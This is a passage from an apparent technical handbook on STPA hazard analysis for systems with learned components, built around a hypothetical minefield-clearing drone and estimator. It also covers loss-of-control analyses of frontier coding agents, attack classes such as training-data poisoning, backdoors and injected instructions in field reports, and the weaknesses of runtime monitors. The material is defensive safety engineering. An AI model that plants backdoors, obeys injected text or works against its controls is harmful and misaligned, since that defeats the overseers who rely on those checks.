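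Conflict between controllers can produce UCA-2 even when no rule is bad and each controller acts reasonably on the information it has. For example, the operator moves the route one lane left to avoid an obstacle while the planner is still assessing the old lane. The planner then reports that "the road" is clear, and the operator takes this to mean the new lane.

Finally, a correct command may not have its intended effect. For example, the planner orders the vehicle to clear the seventh location, the clearing tool jams, and the vehicle reports the location as cleared because it completed its programmed movements. This false report leads the planner to issue UCA-2. Such failures can also cause H-1 directly. If the planner correctly withdraws a declaration but the troops don't receive the radio message, they will keep walking.

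Most of these scenarios involve no broken part, which matches what analysts report from real projects. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley et al., 2026) examines a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Many of the hazards identified came from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient has settled, or trigger the X-ray before checking that the posture is stable. The robot's workflow depends on a stable posture at exactly the moments when tired or uncertain people are least able to guarantee it. The team therefore wrote requirements that block movement or exposure until the necessary confirmations are complete, so that safety depends less on people's timing.

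### Causes that come from learning

An analyst could work through all 21 items without mentioning training. They would record the estimator's errors as "inadequate feedback" and a learned planner's errors as "inadequate control algorithm". These labels are accurate, but they don't identify anything an engineer could fix. The analysis should therefore ask about four causes separately.

A learned component can fail because its training data is unrepresentative. If the supplier photographed mines mainly in dry soil, the estimator has had little chance to learn how they look in a swamp. Analysts won't discover this by looking only at failures in the field. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that the root cause of a learned component's failure may lie in data collection, training or network design, so analysts have to examine those stages as well.

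Overconfident scores are a separate problem because they hide errors from the rest of the system. Many networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each verdict, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a verdict scored 0.99 has a 99% chance of being right. Suppose the estimator scores every "clear" verdict in the swamp at 0.99, although only about 79% are right, as in the earlier calculation for an accuracy of 0.56. For a road of ten such locations, a planner that treats these scores as probabilities will calculate a 90% chance that the road is free of mines, when the true chance is about 10%. Even a planner that handles probabilities correctly will make this error, because the scores it receives are wrong.

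A proxy objective is a measurable target that developers train for in place of what they really want. With mines at one location in four, an estimator that always answered "clear" would be 75% accurate but never detect a mine. Training for accuracy also treats a missed mine and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed mine is worse for soldiers. Senczyszyn and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simulated delivery drone. The drone got past a single tree in still air in all 20 test flights, but it came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The reward had not enforced the separation strictly enough, so they added a penalty for violating it.

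The last cause is an input outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which somebody has shown that the component works. The same drone gives unusually clear figures for this:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those it was trained on. Obstacles can also limit performance without wind, as a cluster of three trees cut the success rate to 90% in still air. These limits are less certain than they appear in the table, because even 20 successes in 20 flights are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. An engineer would want far more flights before relying on the 4.5 figure.

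All four causes can contribute to the same accident. The estimator is weak in swamps because its data came from dry soil, and the accuracy target does not reward caution there. The mission takes it into a swamp anyway, and the planner cannot tell that the estimate is poor because its score is high. Listing these causes separately, rather than as a single "AI error", shows that different people can fix them. The supplier controls the data and the training target, and the operator decides where the system goes.

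### Extensions of STPA for machine learning

Analysts have applied STPA to systems with learned components for about a decade, mostly without examining how those components acquired their behaviour. Qi and colleagues began with 144 papers and found 31 that seriously combined STPA with learning systems, most often in autonomous road vehicles. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the internals of the learned component.

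DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, in which the developers are the controllers. It also divides the network into layers, so that an analyst can ask what each layer might do wrong. The DeepSTPA paper applies the method to an automatic emergency brake controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning. The analysis found unsafe actions in the development loops, such as writing an incomplete reward function because the designer overlooked a secondary goal. One problem it found inside the network was an image-processing layer that moves across its input in steps so large that it loses information.

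The development loops are the more valuable half of DeepSTPA because they bring the reward function into the analysis, along with the people who write and review it. The layer analysis looks weaker. Its remedies include adding variety to the training data and balancing exploration against known good actions, which a competent developer would probably try anyway. Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but takes more time and is harder to do. However, they support this with ratings such as "partially" and "comprehensively" rather than counts of hazards, and a larger diagram would be expected to yield more entries.

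RL-STPA, the method behind the drone results, obtains its loss scenarios from experiments. Analysts still fill in the four types of unsafe control action, but for a whole behaviour instead of a single command. For obstacle avoidance, the entries are failing to avoid a tree, swerving when nothing is there, reacting too late, and reacting with too little force. The last entry fits "stopped too soon or applied too long" only loosely, but it was the useful one, because Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures in wind to reactions that were too weak or too strong. They then use their findings to adjust training, in this case by adding practice in stronger winds. They have not yet published results from the retrained drone. They also acknowledge that their tests show which conditions are associated with failure but not why the network fails, and that a simulation may leave out real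 hazards.

A simpler change is to treat safeguards as controllers. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* does this for software with learned parts, and gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the minefield, a check that rejects doubtful "clear" verdicts could cause UCA-1 by rejecting too many. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with each new safeguard included in the control structure. The extra work is worthwhile because a team that skips it is assuming the safeguard can't cause harm.

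### The Aerospace Corporation's text classifier

Crombie and Byrne carried out one of the earlier full analyses of a system built around language models. The system reads the weekly reports that the Aerospace Corporation's managers write about their customers, to find problems that affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One model marks paragraphs with a negative tone as risks. A second compares these risks across customers and passes those with a similarity score of 65% or more to a person for review.

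The analysis identified 13 control structures and 69 loss scenarios tied to unsafe control actions. Another 86 scenarios started elsewhere, for example with a correct instruction that was not carried out. The analysis led to more than 100 proposed mitigations for the 155 scenarios.

The first hazard on the list is that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. Improving either model wouldn't help, because the models can't detect a risk that nobody wrote down, so the analysis has to cover the whole system. In the corresponding control structure, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report problems and tracks how many negative items come in and from whom. In another of the 13 control structures, a developer tunes the first model until its false alarm rate meets a set requirement.

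Most of the mitigations concern people and procedures, such as design reviews, staffing and clear requirements for tuning. The slides identify two as specific to AI, which are choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs. This emphasis on people and procedures is plausible for an office tool, where people decide what the model reads and what happens to its output.

Some of the hazards would fail the handbook's test. For instance, "Model logic is flawed" is a cause inside one component, not a state of the system. The totals measure how much the analysts wrote, and the slides give no evidence of how many scenarios later occurred or how many mitigations anyone adopted. A second analysis, of a planned system for finding faint objects in infrared images, produced a more concrete result. While the design was still easy to change, the analysis showed that the developers would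 need tools to examine the image data and the statistics from the system's monitors.

### Applications to frontier AI

Since 2025, several groups have applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of this work concerns loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. STPA is a natural candidate for analysing this hazard because it treats every accident as a failure of control.

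*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of prompts for analysts. The prompts cover each part of a generic control loop, from the controller's algorithm and process model to the sensors, actuators and delays, and link characteristics of AI to the ways that part can fail. The worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The prompts are limited to one simple loop during operation. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems of several agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. They also leave out whether a model's goals match those of its developers, and regard it as an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

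The most detailed application so far concerns a coding agent inside the company that develops it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic company from public documents. In their control structure, the controllers are a safety and security team, the software engineers, and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. They defined six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match what the model can do.

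A typical unsafe control action in the analysis is a stop command from the safety team that comes after the agent has already produced harmful output. The person who gives the command may have judged the situation correctly but been delayed by a slow approval procedure or a warning that waited in a queue. Tests of the model alone wouldn't reveal this, because the delay is in the organisation around it.

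Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. One of them, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), applies the same control theory to a written concept before a detailed design exists. They used it to examine the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described four control actions, including the authority to pause a deployment, without naming who carries them out. Companies may well have assigned these roles internally, but outsiders can't verify this.

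The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), comes from Hollnagel and the second resilience tradition. It examines how normal variation in several activities could combine to cause problems even when nothing has failed. The analysis found that a model upgrade can suddenly change the agent's behaviour while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model, and that several safeguards can gradually weaken together under the same pressures.

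Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies intend to operate, without data on what happens in practice, so they did not rank the hazards and can't say whether they are real in any particular company. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers also used a language model to generate candidate loss scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

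That last practice is also suitable for STPA. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI-assisted safety tools. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while the checks still show unresolved errors. For the minefield team, a language model that drafts the table of unsafe control actions is another learned component, and an omission in its draft could lead to H-1, as a missed mine could.

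### What different methods find on the same system

STPA's inventors say it finds everything the older methods find and more. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several comparisons that support this and one that doesn't. The comparisons with numerical results support a more modest claim.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 engineering and computing students, in three groups of seven, analysed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used STPA on one system, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on another and fault trees on the third, and wrote down the software safety requirements it found.

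| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest, so its lead over FMEA falls from 36% to about 10% when measured per minute of work. The figures in the first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", add up to exactly 1, so they are shares of what the students wrote, not of the hazards that exist. They don't measure how much all three methods missed or how much the methods overlapped. Each group wrote a joint report, so the sample was only three reports per method. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and experienced engineers might get different results.

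Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared FMEA and STPA analyses of a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 were common to both. A team that used only STPA would have missed 8 of the 30 distinct hazards, and a team that used only FMEA would have missed 9. In Elizebeth and colleagues' summary, STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures.

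These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same calculation here gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards, which implies that both methods missed five or six. The formula assumes that the two analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. But hazards that are obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to another, so the true number missed is probably higher.

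Good numbers for HAZOP (hazard and operability study) are harder to find. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "early", "late" or "none" to each step of a design to think of deviations. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) uses an emergency braking system to judge how well the four methods suit autonomous vehicles, and discusses combining them. *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (Xia, Xi and colleagues, 2022) examines adaptive cruise control. It concludes that STPA covers more than a combination of HAZOP, fault trees and a standard automotive risk assessment, because it includes interactions between components and human decisions. In the mammography project, Stefanakos and colleagues used a software version of HAZOP for technical and procedural faults and STPA for errors by the radiographer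 and the patient. This division of work is sensible, but it means we can't compare how much each method found, because they were applied to different kinds of problem.

Neither of the quantitative studies tested how well the methods find faults caused by training. The collision-avoidance system had a camera, but the FMEA treated object-detection errors as software defects or device failures, with no entry for unfamiliar conditions or overconfident scores. The figures are a good reason to run FMEA on the minefield vehicle's clearing tool and radio as well as STPA on the whole system, but they are not evidence that either method would reveal the estimator's weakness in swamps. The team therefore has to add its own questions about training.

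## Adding deliberate attack to the analysis

The analysis so far has covered unintended errors. In a real minefield, the people who laid the mines want the troops to step on one, and they may know that a drone and a neural network are searching the ground.

Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extending STPA to losses caused deliberately. They argue that security analysts concentrate too much on threats. A threat can trigger a loss only if the system's structure has let the system drift into a vulnerable state. Engineers control that structure but have little control over who attacks.

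The team keeps its existing losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions, and adds intentional causes when it writes the loss scenarios in step four. For UCA-2, where the planner declares a mined road clear, three of the earlier scenarios gain a second cause.

| Scenario | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator reports mined ground as clear | Swampy ground unlike the training data | A disguised mine | The planner must not mark a location safe on the estimator's verdict alone |
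| The vehicle's "mine found" message never arrives | A hill blocks the radio | Jamming | The planner must treat silence as "unknown" |
| The vehicle reports a location cleared when it is not | The clearing tool jams | Someone has altered the vehicle's software | A sensor on the tool must confirm the clearing |

The central claim of STPA-Sec is that the same design flaws allow both accidents and attacks, so one constraint can often stop both. A controller with a false process model will give the same bad command whether the model became false by accident or through deception. For example, the planner's rule about radio silence works whatever caused the silence.

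Other work also considers deliberate and unintentional causes together. *SAFE and Secure*, a hazard analysis for software-driven systems, separates an error's effect on a component from the error's cause, so the same categories can cover safety faults and an attacker's actions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) defines "AI corruption" to include both deliberate and unintentional manipulation, with heavy rain and fog among the possible sources.

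In the third row of the table, a sensor on the tool will catch a jam, but if it reports through the vehicle's computer, whoever altered the software can fake the sensor's readings too. The constraint must therefore also require the readings to reach the planner by a path the vehicle's computer cannot change. An analyst considering only accidents would have little reason to add this requirement.

### How an attacker differs from bad luck

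Fog occurs regardless of where the mines are, but an attacker can choose the conditions in which the system does worst. Suppose each disguise has a 4% chance of hiding a mine from the estimator, independently of the others. An attacker who can try 50 disguises on a copy of the network has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%, chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it on every mine. The estimator's average miss rate is almost useless for estimating this risk.

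The attacker may not need an exact copy of the model, because some attacks transfer from one model to another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, recommends testing against "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system. This assumption gives the worst case, though few real attackers know that much. It also covers adaptive attackers, who know which defences are in place and design their attacks to evade them.

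Attackers can also combine causes. If the estimator misses 4% of mines and the radio loses one message in 100, both failures will coincide by chance for about one mine in 2,500. A safety engineer might reasonably accept that figure. But someone who disguises a mine and jams the radio as the vehicle passes causes both failures at once, so multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the likelihood of both occurring.

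An attacker can also exploit safeguards. Suppose the team adds a rule that the troops halt whenever the estimator and the vehicle disagree. This protects them in fog. But an attacker who notices the rule can scatter scrap that looks like mines from the air, forcing repeated halts until time runs out. The rule still prevents deaths (L-1), but the attacker can easily use it to make the mission fail (L-2). The one-constraint claim holds here only if the team then analyses the safeguard itself as a controller.

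Some attacks involve no wrong command. If the enemy copies the planner's map, every command and report may be correct, yet the enemy knows where the troops will walk. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that STPA-Sec neglects confidentiality and gives analysts too little guidance on information security. It proposes an analysis based on data flows instead. The criticism of the guidance is fair, though a team using STPA-Sec can still list a leak as a loss. The minefield team should add L-4, "the enemy learns the planned route", and then trace who can read each message as well as who can command whom.

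### Where attacks enter the control structure

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives in service. This classification fits a control structure well, because each thing an attacker can control corresponds to a place on the diagram. The placements and examples below are illustrative.

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Point on the control structure | In the minefield |
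|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the training examples, and sometimes their labels | The data that developers use in the training loop | The estimator learns to overlook one type of mine |
| Hidden backdoor | Training examples, and later an input containing a trigger | The training loop and the drone's feedback | The estimator works normally until a chosen pattern appears |
| Altered input, or evasion | What the sensor records | The feedback from the ground to the planner | A disguised mine |
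| Injected instructions | A document or message that a language model reads | Any feedback path into a language-model controller | Text in a field report changes the planner's behaviour |
| Supply-chain compromise | The model, its code or its data before delivery | The links between the supplier and the team | The estimator arrives already altered |

The classes overlap, since a supplier's compromised model may well contain a backdoor.

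Backdoor attacks usually require control of both the training data and the inputs in service, and according to Vassilev and colleagues they are the only attacks in the literature that do. In principle, defenders can stop them at either point. In a minefield the enemy already controls the ground that the drone photographs, so defenders can only intervene in training, but the Operation Safe Passage teams had to accept their estimator as supplied. Retraining it might not have helped, because researchers have found backdoors that persist after the buyer trains the model further.

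A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so instructions injected into text meant only to inform it can also direct it. If the route planner is a language model that reads field reports, a feedback arrow on the control diagram can also carry commands, and whoever wrote the report can act as a controller who isn't on the diagram. As one mitigation, Vassilev and colleagues describe letting the model interact with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. For example, the planner could accept reports only as fixed fields for location, time and result, with no free text.

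Two further kinds of attack require only that the attacker can query the model. Energy-latency attacks slow the model down, which could leave too little time to cross (H-3). Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data, which the enemy could use to design better disguises.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, adds the attacker's route to the analysis. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The July 2026 release of ATLAS groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, such as reconnaissance, gaining access to a model, preparing the attack and causing the final impact. Several of these aims concern places that mission diagrams tend to omit. For example, "Lateral movement", added in October 2025, covers intruders moving from an ordinary computer into training pipelines or stores of finished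 models. According to the entry, AI agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

"AI model access" can include access to the physical environment where the system collects its data. An enemy in the minefield already has that access and can use it without a computer.

The team should address ordinary computer security as well as attacks on learned components. The National Academies found that conventional threats, such as software flaws and dishonest insiders, often outweigh the new ones. An attacker who can edit the planner's map doesn't need to cause errors in the estimator. The team should add the maintenance laptop and the update server to its control structure, because both can change the information the controllers use.

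### Zero trust for components nobody can inspect

Compromised components are hard to find and remove. The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible backdoor trigger. A patch of six by six black and white squares can form 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion. Trying each one once, at a thousand a second, would take more than two years, and that covers only one patch size at one position in one image. Altered inputs are no easier to catch. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting them is equivalent to classifying them correctly, which the network is already failing to do.

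*A zero-trust methodology for security of complex systems with machine learning components* (Hale, van Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) addresses the risk that someone has manipulated a learned component without the buyer's knowledge, which is possible because nobody can fully inspect a complex one. It combines zero trust, which the U.S. Navy sums up as "never trust, always verify", with defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that an attacker who gets through one still faces others.

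For a learned component, this means assuming that it may already be compromised, limiting what it can reach, and checking what it reports. In the minefield, the estimator would receive images and return a location, a verdict and a score. It could not command the vehicle, edit the map or use the radio. An attacker who fully controlled the estimator could then do little except send false verdicts, and the planner would not mark ground safe on those alone.

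Learned components need different checks from the computers that zero trust was designed for. Ordinary zero-trust tools establish who sent a message and whether the sender had permission. A backdoored estimator can send a false message and still pass both checks, because it is the real estimator and is allowed to report. The planner therefore needs evidence about the ground from another source, such as the vehicle or a different type of sensor. NIST's general guidance on zero trust does not mention training data or attacks on running models, so a team that follows it faithfully could still miss this problem.

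Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise designers to treat models as untrusted components, because most defences inside the model rest on experimental evidence and may fail against a new attack. Limits around the model depend less on predicting the attack, but they can fail too. Layers help only to the extent that one break-in doesn't defeat several of them, and a single stolen maintenance password might let an attacker through all of them.

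### The surveillance drone and the coastal patrol

Hale and colleagues demonstrate the method on an uncrewed aircraft with an advanced module for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They emphasise the threat of a backdoor that makes a learned component behave unpredictably, and their method aims to prevent such an attack and reduce its consequences.

Suppose the module identifies vehicles, and a backdoor makes it report one type of military truck as a bus. If the module has no access to the flight controls, the aircraft can still fly home. If an analyst compares the report with radar tracks or earlier pictures, the analyst may still identify the truck. The first protection is much stronger because engineers can check the design to verify that the module has no connection to the flight controls, whereas the analyst's comparison may fail for the same reason the module did, for example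 if the truck is disguised.

The case is inspired by real systems but is fictional and idealised. Engineers can use it to learn how to apply the method, but because there is no aircraft to attack or measure, it can't show how many attacks the method would stop or how much weight, power use and delay the extra checks would add.

*Model Based Resilience Engineering for Design and Assessment of Mission Critical Systems* extends the same group's thinking from one aircraft to the fleet of drones and surface vessels on coastal patrol. The chapter's references suggest the range of problems such a patrol might face. They cover jamming and faking satellite navigation signals, backdoors in neural networks, a large supply-chain attack in 2021, and the US surveillance drone that came down in Iran in 2011.

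A fleet changes the problem because vehicles act on one another's reports. If a compromised drone reports a suspicious boat, three vessels might leave their stations to chase it, and the real smuggler could pass through the gap. Under zero trust, a vessel would check the report, perhaps with its own radar, before leaving its station. Using both aircraft and boats helps because they observe the water in different ways, but many drones with the same software don't add this protection, since one backdoor would affect them all. This example is again hypothetical, and the chapter is better evidence that engineers can model such a fleet than that the fleet would survive a capable enemy.

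*Zero-Trust for the System Design Lifecycle* (Van Bossuyt, Hale and colleagues, 2023) extends the principle to the people and tools that create a system, including the generative algorithms that engineers increasingly use to produce designs. Its aim is that no single bad actor, human or AI, can cause a failure at any stage from design to disposal. In the minefield's training loop, this might mean that whoever labels the data can't also approve the finished estimator. The article is a proposal and a research agenda, so it doesn't settle whether a project could afford so much checking.

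Tools for putting zero trust into system models are beginning to appear. *Zero Trust Architecture Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes a library of components in AADL, a modelling language for embedded systems. Engineers can reuse them in their own models instead of designing each protection from scratch.

In the 2024 Trident Warrior exercise, the U.S. Navy achieved a zero-trust architecture with a squadron of uncrewed surface vessels. Scott Jasper, the principal investigator, said this was important for showing that the chosen cyber defences were viable. The exercise concerned networks more than learned components.

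Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan point out in *Zero Trust at Sea* that ships often have slow, intermittent links that an enemy may be trying to disrupt. Under those conditions, strict zero trust can also interrupt functions that the mission depends on. In the minefield, likewise, the planner may reject a true "mine found" message if the ground vehicle must renew its credentials with a server it can't reach. The hazard analysis therefore needs a separate entry for a failed check, and someone has to decide in advance what the system does after one.

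### Starting from losses or from threats

Many security teams would start this analysis with the attacker instead. STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action), disclosure of information, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Analysts apply it to each part of a system and each data flow. A kill chain, which Lockheed Martin adapted from military targeting, models an intrusion as a series of stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The defender tries to break the chain at any stage.

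These methods reveal weaknesses and enemy activity that the control structure does not show. Asking STRIDE's question about disclosure would have immediately revealed that the route map was readable. A kill chain would show the enemy obtaining a copy of the estimator and rehearsing disguises weeks before the mission, when the control structure shows no activity. The team could then guard the estimator more closely.

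Threat catalogues also draw on what attackers have done. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS and identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one may stop several attacks. STPA-Sec has no equivalent way to identify which defence would hinder attackers most.

The analysis should start from losses because the list of threats keeps growing. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one phase of a project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. ATLAS now has monthly releases. A defence built around an older list could be out of date before the system enters service, but the rule against trusting the estimator's verdict alone would still apply. STRIDE's list is more stable, but STRIDE alone doesn't identify which tampered message could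 kill someone. A search for attackers would also miss the planner's rule about average risk, which could send troops onto a mine with no enemy involved.

Beling and McDermott add two practical arguments for the loss-driven approach. First, a control structure doesn't depend on the choice of components, so a team can keep it after replacing the estimator. Second, the approach leads to better tests, because engineers can measure how quickly their own system detects bad verdicts, whereas a defence against an adversary's methods is difficult to test even under operational conditions. Fleming adds in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* that cybersecurity, the tradition that threat-driven methods come from, developed around pure information systems and has paid less attention to systems that act on the physical world.

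The disagreement matters most when the team has to decide whether the response can ignore the cause. In the first few minutes it usually can, since the troops should halt either way, but afterwards the cause matters a great deal. Clear pictures are good evidence that the estimator is usable again after fog lifts, but much weaker evidence after an attack, because a backdoored estimator performs normally until the next trigger. Beling and McDermott's preference for common responses is sound for containment, but restoring trust in the estimator requires some knowledge of the attacker.

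The two approaches combine easily in practice, and it is better to begin with losses. Beling and McDermott add STPA-Sec to the US Defense Department's cyber table-top exercise, in which participants talk through possible attacks and their effects on a mission. The minefield team could similarly take each ATLAS tactic in turn and look for a new route to an unsafe control action, or for a loss missing from the list. It should be slow to discard tactics that seem to reveal neither. For example, stealing a copy of the estimator causes no wrong command at the time, but it lets the enemy test those 50 disguises on the copy.

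## Detecting that a learned component can no longer be relied on

Before engineers can build a monitor for a loss scenario such as "the estimator reports mined ground as clear", the team has to decide what the monitor will measure, how quickly it must raise an alarm, and how many false alarms the mission can tolerate.

It can't measure the error itself, because nobody knows where the mines are. The monitor has to measure something that tends to accompany the error. If the cause is swampy ground unlike the training data, the picture should look unusual, so the team might write this requirement:

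**R-2:** The monitor must flag at least 95% of pictures from outside the estimator's operating envelope within 5 seconds, and no more than 5% of pictures from inside it.

The numbers should come from the hazards. Suppose 2% of pictures come from outside the envelope. If 5% of those are missed, one in every 1,000 pictures taken is outside the envelope and undetected, which the team can weigh against the agreed limit on the chance of a remaining mine (H-1). The false-alarm limit comes from the hazard of having too little time left to cross (H-3). If the drone takes one picture of each of the 100 locations and each alarm sends the ground vehicle on a four-minute check, a 5% rate means about five false alarms and 20 lost minutes. A mission with ten minutes to spare would need half that rate. The five seconds come from the time budget worked out below.

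Research on monitors more often reports the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a random outside input a higher alarm score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found in tests on industrial images that an AUROC above 0.9 does not guarantee low error rates at the strict thresholds that safety requires. A requirement should therefore state the two rates, as R-2 does.

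### What an alarm is worth

Most of the alarms that R-2 allows would be false. Of 10,000 pictures, 200 come from outside the envelope, and the monitor flags 190 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. Only 190 of the 680 alarms, about 28%, are correct. Operators who find that nearly three in four alarms are false will probably start to ignore them.

This figure depends on the conditions as well as the monitor. On a day when fog puts half the images outside the envelope, 95% of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

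One remedy is to photograph each location twice and raise an alarm only if the monitor flags both pictures. If its errors on the two pictures are independent, it flags both for 0.95² × 200, or about 180, of the outside locations and 0.05² × 9,800, or about 25, of the others. About 88% of alarms are right. However, the monitor now misses almost 10% of the outside locations instead of 5%. To meet R-2 under this rule, it would have to flag about 97.5% of the pictures of outside locations.

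The monitor's errors on two pictures taken seconds apart are unlikely to be independent. If a harmless puddle causes a false alarm once, it will probably do so again. If a second false alarm follows the first 60% of the time, the monitor wrongly flags 294 locations, and only 38% of its alarms are correct. If every alarm repeats, that figure falls back to 28%, and the second picture only adds delay. A second look from a different angle, or with a different sensor, is much more useful.

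### Inputs outside the operating envelope

The most direct way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to compare each one with the training data. Distance scores do this with features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. Engineers record the average features μ of each class in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new input with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

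D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The monitor raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. The matrix gives more weight to departures that are rare in training. If the features are uncorrelated, a 5-unit departure adds 0.25 to D² for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, and 25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

A density score is −log p(x), where p is a probability model fitted to the training data. It triggers an alarm when it is too high, because an input like x would then have been rare in training. Reconstruction methods, one of four families in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), typically train a network to compress and rebuild normal images. Their score is the error ‖x − x̂‖² between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂, and it should be large for unfamiliar images.

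These scores are good at catching gross changes such as a covered lens or heavy noise, but much worse at catching an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped. Density scores have a different weakness because they measure how rare an input is among normal inputs, which is not the same as how likely it is to come from somewhere else. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit the normal data less well, its detection improved.

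Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from 655 mislabelled photographs in a standard image collection, each showing something outside the collection's 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, as in R-2, the best of 21 detectors on conventionally trained classifiers flagged only 35.6% of these photographs. If 2% of inputs were like these, about 13% of alarms would be correct. The photographs are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for known classes, but an enemy who disguises a mine is also trying to get it mistaken for something known.

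An unfamiliar input also need not be one that the component gets wrong, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, show how much this matters. They tested three simple monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated landing images:

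- A position check compared the aircraft's position and angles with the specified approach path.
- An image check measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme in the training data.
- An internal check rejected detections whose final-layer values fell outside the range recorded for correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the published results.

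| Monitor | Network errors caught | Correct images rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image check | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal check | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the position and image checks hardly helped. The three together caught about half the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Dario and colleagues accept that monitors that reduce availability this much are not ready for safety-critical use.

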